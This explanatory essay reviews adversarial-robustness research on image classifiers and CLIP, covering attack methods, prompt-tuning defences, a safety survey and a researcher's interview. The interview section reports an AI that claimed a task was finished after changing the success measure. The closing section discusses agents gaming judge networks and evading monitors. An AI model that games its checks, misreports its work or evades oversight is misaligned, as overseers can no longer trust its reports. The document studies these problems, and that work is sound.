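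Wang and colleagues introduced the first-order stationary condition to monitor training, but it is also useful for testing. If its value is still high when PGD stops, the attack hasn't converged and the measured robustness may be too high. This can happen with TRADES, because its training is sometimes unstable and produces a network that looks more robust than it is. Some of those networks recover later in training. One proposed remedy is to add random noise to the inputs whenever the condition's value passes a threshold.

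In tests for *Auto-ART* (2026), the condition flagged 11 of 12 setups known to hide useful gradients. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 64% to 100%. A low value doesn't rule out hidden gradients, because the measure is also low wherever the loss is flat.

### A cheaper attack and a million images

AutoAttack is slow, which matters when there are many images to test. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, kept MD's two stages but measured the margin in probabilities:

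$$\ell_{\text{pm}} = p_{\max} - p_y.$$

Since the gradient of a probability $p$ is $p$ times the gradient of $\log p$, this becomes

$$\nabla \ell_{\text{pm}} = p_y\,\nabla(-\log p_y) + p_{\max}\,\nabla(\log p_{\max}).$$

The first part pushes the correct class down and the second pushes its closest rival up. If the correct class has a probability of 0.6 and the rival 0.3, their weights are 0.6 and 0.3. The rival's weight grows with its probability, so the attack increasingly concentrates on it. Unlike the logit margin, this loss also depends on the other classes, because every logit affects the probabilities.

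They tested this probability margin attack (PMA) on 29 leading models from RobustBench. Its scores were within 0.4 points of AutoAttack's on all of them, and it matched or beat AutoAttack on three of the ten CIFAR-10 models. On one ImageNet model it took 718 seconds, about 3% of AutoAttack's 22,328. PMA+, which combines PMA with the targeted Auto-PGD attack, beat AutoAttack on all 29 models in a quarter of the running time, though only by 0.02 to 0.15 points.

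A combination of 17 attacks lowered AutoAttack's score by less than 0.2 points on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 models. On the tenth, a defence that mixes classifiers, the score fell from 68.06% to 67.07%. These small drops suggest that AutoAttack misses little on these models, but even 17 attacks give only an upper bound on robustness, and many of them were variants of PGD.

For the large-scale test, Xie and colleagues built CC1M, a set of a million images from Conceptual Captions, a collection of captioned pictures from the web. They first removed placeholders and meaningless icons. To filter out unusual pictures, they then used local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure that had failed as a defence against attacks. They calculated it for each image from CLIP's internal representation and kept the million images closest to the median.

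The CC1M images have no ImageNet labels to check predictions against, so Xie and colleagues measured relative robustness, the share of images for which the attack fails to change the model's own prediction. For the top five ImageNet models, this share fell from above 59% on ImageNet to below 19% on CC1M, and the models' ranking changed.

I don't think the number of images explains this gap, although Xie and colleagues present it as one between small and large evaluations. Relative robustness was already between 16.3% and 17.6% on a random 10,000 images, which they used because running AutoAttack on the full set would have taken months. The images were also of a different kind. Many web pictures may show nothing that belongs to an ImageNet class, so the model has to guess, and an attack can probably change a guess more easily. They acknowledge this mismatch and ran further tests with CLIP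 because of it. The result is still a useful warning that robustness on a benchmark may not carry over to other pictures, but it doesn't show that finding this out takes a million images.

### Transfer through skip connections

All the attacks above except Square Attack need the network's weights. An attacker without the weights can query the target network or develop the attack on a surrogate network. Using a surrogate avoids sending the target thousands of suspicious requests, but the attack can overfit to the surrogate by exploiting quirks that the target doesn't share.

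*Skip Connections Matter* uses the structure of residual networks to reduce this problem. In such a network, each block adds its output to its input. For two blocks,

$$z_1 = z_0 + f_1(z_0), \qquad z_2 = z_1 + f_2(z_1).$$

Treating each quantity as a single number, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dz_2}{dz_0} = (1+f_2')(1+f_1') = 1 + f_1' + f_2' + f_2'f_1'.$$

The four terms are the four routes through the network: past both blocks, through the first only, through the second only, and through both. The skip gradient method multiplies each block's gradient by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

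$$1 + \gamma f_1' + \gamma f_2' + \gamma^2 f_2'f_1'.$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$, the route that skips both blocks has a weight of 1, each route through one block has a weight of 0.5, and the route through both has a weight of 0.25. In a network with ten blocks, the route through all ten would have a weight of about 0.001. The weighting changes only the attacker's gradient, so the network's predictions stay the same.

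The attack uses only the gradient's sign, so shrinking the whole gradient would not change the attack, but reweighting the routes can flip the sign. If $f_1' = 2$ and $f_2' = -1.5$, the ordinary gradient is $1 + 2 - 1.5 - 3 = -1.5$. With $\gamma = 0.5$ it becomes $1 + 1 - 0.75 - 0.75 = +0.5$, and the attack moves the pixel in the opposite direction.

This may help because the detailed computation inside the blocks is more specific to the surrogate than the signal that passes through the shortcuts. Wu and colleagues tested examples from several surrogates on ten other networks and found large improvements in transfer, including when they combined the method with earlier transfer techniques. In a small experiment on ImageNet, they transferred examples from ResNet-18 to VGG19, which has no skip connections, so the attack doesn't depend on the target sharing the surrogate's shortcuts. The extended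 version, *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"*, also describes this experiment.

A fair comparison of transfer methods requires the same surrogates, targets, budget and number of steps, and equal care in choosing each method's settings. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, changing only the surrogate moved the target's accuracy by 22 points, which could easily exceed the effect of a better method. If researchers pick $\gamma$ by trying several values on the target networks, they use information that a real attacker may not have, and they should at least tune the competing methods in the same way.

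### One perturbation for many versions of CLIP

The attacks so far compute a new perturbation for every image. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) instead looks for a universal perturbation, a single pattern that an attacker can add to any image. On a given model, a shared pattern can't do more damage than separate ones:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(h(x_i+\delta),y_i\big)\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell\big(h(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big).$$

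The advantage is that the attacker computes it once and can then apply it to images that didn't exist at the time.

X-Transfer attacks CLIP, a model that developers reuse for many purposes. Earlier work had shown that CLIP's encoders are vulnerable to perturbations made for a particular image. X-Transfer aims for perturbations that work on new images, other kinds of images, other models and other tasks, all at once. The paper calls this "super transferability" and describes the weakness as a universal vulnerability of CLIP models.

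If one pattern affects many versions of CLIP, switching versions gives less protection than it seems to. Keeping the weights secret may not help much either if the attacker has access to similar public models. A robustness test on one version of CLIP and one task would miss both problems.

### Judging a robustness claim

For a new defence, these checks would catch most of the errors described here:

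- Look for a score under AutoAttack or something at least as strong, and go by the lowest score from any attack. A high PGD score alone means little, particularly if training used label smoothing.
- Find out whether someone who understood the defence designed an attack for it. AutoAttack is a minimum, and a defence can fool it too.
- Check that the attacks converged. More steps, more restarts or a different loss shouldn't lower the score much.
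- Be suspicious if transferred examples or random search do better than white-box attacks. The white-box attack has probably failed.
- Compare accuracy on unaltered images with the same architecture under ordinary training.
- Note the budget and the test images. A score for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 says little about larger changes or other kinds of pictures.

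## Large models and whether robustness is a safety property

### Tuning the prompt instead of the model

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute on a large model, because each attack step requires a forward and a backward pass through the whole model. So from 2023, Ma's group worked on defences that keep CLIP's weights fixed and train far fewer parameters.

This is possible because CLIP classifies by comparison. Its image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers $e$, called an embedding, and its text encoder does the same for a sentence such as "a photo of a cat". The user writes one sentence per class, and CLIP computes

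$$p(y \mid e) = \frac{\exp\big(\text{sim}(e, w_y)/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(\text{sim}(e, w_k)/\tau\big)},$$

where $w_k$ is the embedding of the sentence for class $k$. The cosine similarity, sim, is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The small constant $\tau$ magnifies the differences. An attacker changes the pixels to move $e$, and the defender can respond by moving the sentence embeddings.

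Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, replaced the words "a photo of a" with 32 vectors that don't have to correspond to real words. Their method, AdvPT, takes three steps:

1. Run PGD once on each training image, looking for the perturbation that changes its embedding most.
2. Store the embeddings of the attacked images. The image encoder never changes, so they stay valid throughout training.
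3. Adjust the 32 vectors until the stored embeddings match the sentences for their correct classes as well as possible.

Suppose an attacked picture of a cat has a similarity of 0.22 to the cat sentence and 0.25 to the dog sentence. With $\tau = 0.01$ and only these two classes, CLIP gives "dog" a probability of 95%. If tuning changes the similarities to 0.26 and 0.24, "cat" gets 88%.

These results are for ViT-B/16, the smaller of the two CLIP models they tested. The test attack had a budget of 16/255, twice the budget used in training.

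| Dataset | Unaltered, handwritten prompt | Unaltered, AdvPT | PGD, handwritten prompt | PGD, AdvPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food101 | 86.1% | 84.4% | 14.0% | 38.8% |
| Pets | 89.1% | 91.3% | 24.4% | 41.9% |
| Flowers | 71.4% | 87.6% | 6.4% | 37.4% |
| ImageNet | 66.1% | 69.1% | 6.6% | 19.9% |

On Food101, AdvPT gained 24.8 points of robust accuracy and lost 1.7 points on unaltered images. On the other seven datasets, accuracy on unaltered images went up, but this overstates AdvPT's advantage over handwritten prompts, because only AdvPT's prompts were trained on labelled images from each task. AdvPT was somewhat less accurate on unaltered images than CoOp, an earlier method that tunes prompts on such images, so gaining robustness did reduce accuracy. The extra data alone doesn't explain the robustness, because an ordinary classifier trained on ViT-B/16's embeddings never scored above 13.8%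 under PGD.

The attack was also weaker than the budget suggests. Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows about CLIP's weights but not about the prompt tuning, so the attack wasn't adaptive. Randomly rescaling the images, without any tuning, raised accuracy on Food101 from 14.0% to 79.0%, but an attacker who expected the rescaling could look for perturbations that survive it. AutoAttack, which targets the match between image and text, reduced undefended CLIP's accuracy to 0%. With AdvPT, the smaller model kept between 4.4% and 28.9% accuracy, depending on the dataset.

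### Adapting to each image, and correcting inside the network

Prompts tuned for one dataset may not suit another, and a developer with a new task may have no labelled images. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *TAPT*, therefore tuned the prompts separately for each test image, without using labels. TAPT starts from prompts that are already adversarially tuned on ImageNet. It makes randomly altered copies of the test image, keeps the ones that CLIP classifies most confidently, and takes a single gradient step on the prompts to reduce

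$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{entropy}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}.$$

It then classifies the image and resets the prompts. The prompts in this method are vectors added to the inputs of both encoders.

The entropy term is low when the average prediction over the copies is confident. A 60:40 split between dog and cat has an entropy of 0.67, and a 90:10 split has 0.33. Since the term doesn't use a label, reducing the entropy could make CLIP more certain of the wrong answer. The other two terms may counteract this by pulling the mean and variance of the copies' embeddings at each layer towards values computed in advance from ImageNet. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ uses values obtained with adversarially tuned prompts, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}$ uses those from ordinarily tuned prompts.

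On 11 datasets, Wang and colleagues reported robustness gains under AutoAttack of at least 48.9% over the original CLIP. Their attacker knows the model's weights but perturbs the image before inference, and the defence is then tuned on the perturbed image. A harder test would let the attacker simulate this tuning and choose a perturbation that still works afterwards.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NAP-Tuning*, acknowledged that the first paper had assumed a restricted attacker. They gave the new attacker access to both encoders and the text prompts. They also added small trainable two-layer networks, called TokenRefiners, and trainable prompts at several layers of both encoders. CLIP represents each patch of an image as a vector $z$, and a refiner replaces it with $z + R(z)$. The ideal correction $R(z)$ is $-\Delta$ if an attack has shifted the vector by $\Delta$, and zero if the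 image is unaltered.

Under AutoAttack, they reported improvements of 32.3% and 31.3% over the strongest earlier methods on two versions of CLIP. They argue that robustness needs more capacity than a few prompt vectors provide. In the first paper, using more text vectors hadn't reliably helped, which suggests that the kind of capacity matters as well as the amount. The new method loses some of AdvPT's speed because its trained parts change what the image encoder computes, so training can't rely on a fixed store of embeddings.

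### Where adversarial attacks fit in large-model safety

Ma's group also studies large models other than CLIP. For *Safety at Scale*, Ma and colleagues collected 390 technical papers on six kinds of model: vision models, language models, models like CLIP that match images to text, models that write text about images, image and video generators, and agents, which use tools and take actions. The field grew quickly, with 24 of these papers from 2022 and 223 from 2024. The published version, from September 2025, has "Large Model and Agent Safety" in its title.

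Adversarial attacks are one of ten threats in the survey. The others are backdoors, data poisoning, jailbreaks, prompt injection (instructions hidden in material a model reads), attacks that waste computing power, three ways of extracting data or copying models, and attacks specific to agents. Jailbreaks, adversarial attacks and backdoors had received the most research, and Ma's group has worked on all three.

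About 60% of the papers concerned attacks, and Ma and colleagues called for more work on defence. They also criticised how researchers measure safety. An attack's success rate doesn't measure how much harm a successful attack would do, and developers may have trained their models on old public test sets. Many defences need access to a model's internals, which users of a commercial model don't have. TAPT and NAP-Tuning also need this access, although they take much less computation than retraining.

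They also name detection as a gap, and suggest that stronger attacks may be easier to detect and that detectors should trigger other defences. Ma's own LID detector gives a reason for caution, since attackers evaded it with examples that the model misclassified with higher confidence.

Isolated weaknesses are more serious in agents. An agent might misread an altered image, pass the error to its language model and act on the result. Ma and colleagues warn of such cascading failures and say that researchers still don't understand well how a weakness in vision affects language.

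### Ma's views on AI safety and governance

In September 2026 Ma gave an interview to The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems (Zhang Jing 张静, 2026, *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？*, "When AI starts upgrading itself, how do humans keep hold of the steering wheel?"). Ma's team is working on a safe version of this. He said that in that research an AI sometimes reported that it had finished a task when it had actually changed the measure of success.

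Ma argued that safety should be part of training the base model. Developers often train first, test later, and then patch the problems with more data. If a self-improving model spends a week learning to cut corners, that week of computing time is wasted. He thinks alignment based on examples of acceptable content is too weak for agents, whose behaviour depends heavily on the goals and rewards developers set. His team is looking for ways to build limits into training from the start.

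He also said that researchers mostly solve 9,999 cases out of 10,000. The remaining one rarely appears, but its consequences can be serious. Searching for it may be expensive and bring little commercial return, but he considers it worthwhile as science.

Adversarial examples don't come up in the interview, so any link to Ma's robustness research is an inference, but the methods are clearly similar. If a failure occurs in one in 10,000 random trials, a tester needs about 30,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it. A directed search can be far more efficient, as Ma's group found when it tested defences with imbalanced gradients.

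Ma recommended that independent third parties monitor what agents do in offices, finance and government, and what data they might leak. He described AI as essentially a tool and called talk of an AI apocalypse exaggerated. But he also said that without clear limits, AI could develop into powerful agents that lack effective constraints and that people might struggle to understand and control.

Ma praised China's AI governance standards as broad, quick to respond and balanced, and said the authorities consult many companies before publishing them. He said the EU bans high-risk applications, but its AI Act bans a narrower set of practices and allows most "high-risk" systems under strict requirements. He also said some Europeans fear the law will stifle innovation. Ma expects rules to become stricter as AI becomes more autonomous, but he doesn't want them to block technical progress.

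### Adversarial examples as misaligned perception

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) argue more directly that robustness belongs to AI safety. In their view, adversarial examples exist because networks and people disagree about an enormous number of images. A person would call only a tiny fraction of all possible images cats, but a network may confidently label a vast range of images as cats, including ones that look like pure noise to people.

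For each class, they studied the region of images to which a network gives a probability above 0.9. They sampled it by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network was confident enough. They then estimated the region's dimension in two ways. The first is the participation ratio,

$$d_{\text{PR}} = \frac{(\sum_j \lambda_j)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where each $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along one independent direction. Three equal variances give a dimension of 3. Variances of 10, 1 and 1 give only 1.4, because almost all the variation is along one direction. The second estimate uses the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours.

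For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with no robustness, they found:

| Measure | Network's class region | Natural images of a class |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Two nearest neighbours | at least 500 | about 20 |

Salvatore and colleagues' main illustration contrasts 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions with about 20 for natural images. The two numbers come from different measures, but the gap is huge by either measure. CLIP showed the same pattern, and its region for a string of gibberish was as high-dimensional as its region for "a photo of a bedroom".

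LID describes the surroundings of a single input inside the network. Salvatore and colleagues measure a whole class region in pixel space, including images far from any photograph, and need no attacked images. They also argue that leaving the natural-image region can't fully explain adversarial examples, since other researchers have found some inside that region.

High dimension could explain why small changes are enough. In a simplified model, each dimension the region lacks adds 1/6 to the expected squared distance from a random image to the region. A 20-dimensional region lacks 3,052 dimensions, which adds about 509, while a 3,060-dimensional region lacks 12, which adds 2. The total squared distance also depends on the region's size, and in the simulation it fell from about 500 to about 50. Changing every CIFAR-10 pixel value by 8/255, the usual budget, gives a squared distance of only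 about 3, so the simplified model shows the trend but doesn't show that an attack would succeed within that budget.

The stronger evidence comes from 18 real networks, including one from Ma's group. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional regions, though the participation ratio was still about 250 for the most robust ones. Samples from a few of their lowest-dimensional classes were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer, but most samples from the 18 networks looked like noise.

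This correlation doesn't establish that high dimension causes the weakness. Robust networks are generally less confident, typically assigning 60% to 70% confidence to CIFAR-10 images they label correctly, while many ordinary networks assign 95% or more. A fixed threshold of 0.9 therefore selects unusually confident cases in a robust network and normal ones in an ordinary network, which could explain some of the difference in dimension. Repeating the measurement with a threshold adjusted to each network's usual confidence would help test this.

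### Three objections and how far the replies go

Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that real attackers often have no reason to keep their changes small. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign. Ma and colleagues make a similar point about jailbreaks, which have no perturbation budget and are therefore harder to defend against.

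Small changes are still a useful minimum test, as Carlini and colleagues argued, because they expose weak models. But passing doesn't make a model safe, and a score at 8/255 is almost no evidence of how well a model resists jailbreaks.

Richard Ren and colleagues raised a different concern in *Safetywashing* (2024), that scores on a safety benchmark may mostly track general capability, so developers could present ordinary progress as progress on safety. Robust accuracy under strong attacks avoids this problem fairly well, because it doesn't simply rise with ordinary accuracy. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network in Salvatore and colleagues' comparison labels 94.78% of unaltered images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0%, and adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on unaltered images.

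The objection still applies to weak tests. In Zhang and colleagues' 2023 experiments, the larger CLIP model scored 34.3% on Food101 under PGD without a defence, compared with 14.0% for the smaller one. AutoAttack reduced both scores to zero, so the larger model's higher score under PGD does not show that it is safer.

Javier Rando and colleagues argued in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that attacks on language models are harder to define and measure than attacks on classifiers. With a classifier, the evaluator can compare the output with a label and measure the perturbation by subtraction. A chatbot can give any answer, so someone has to decide whether it is harmful. Ma and colleagues point out that a perfect judge of jailbreaks would also be a perfect jailbreak detector, and nobody has built one.

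As a partial solution, they suggest testing agents with a limited set of actions. It is much easier to check whether an agent sent a confidential file than whether an essay is dangerous. Open-ended answers remain as hard to judge as before, though. The objection is about measurement, so it is no reason to think that resistance to attack is unimportant.

### An attacker's aims and the model's own

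Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a "warmup problem" for alignment. The comparison works for perception, since a network and a person can disagree about what is in a picture, but it is much less useful for understanding what a model is trying to do. A well-meaning agent could be fooled by an altered image, and making a harmful agent more robust might only help it pursue its aims more reliably.

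The cheating AI in Ma's interview is an example of this second problem. As he describes it, the AI changed the measure of success on its own, without an attacker altering its input, so resistance to small pixel changes wouldn't have stopped it.

The two problems overlap when one model evaluates another. If an agent is trained to get high scores from a judge network, it may learn to produce work that the judge rates too highly, much as PGD finds images that a classifier gets wrong. This can happen without an outside attacker, and the judge's robustness directly affects what the agent learns. The same applies to a monitor that an agent is trying to evade. Ma and colleagues worry about the reliability of such oversight systems and ask who would monitor them.
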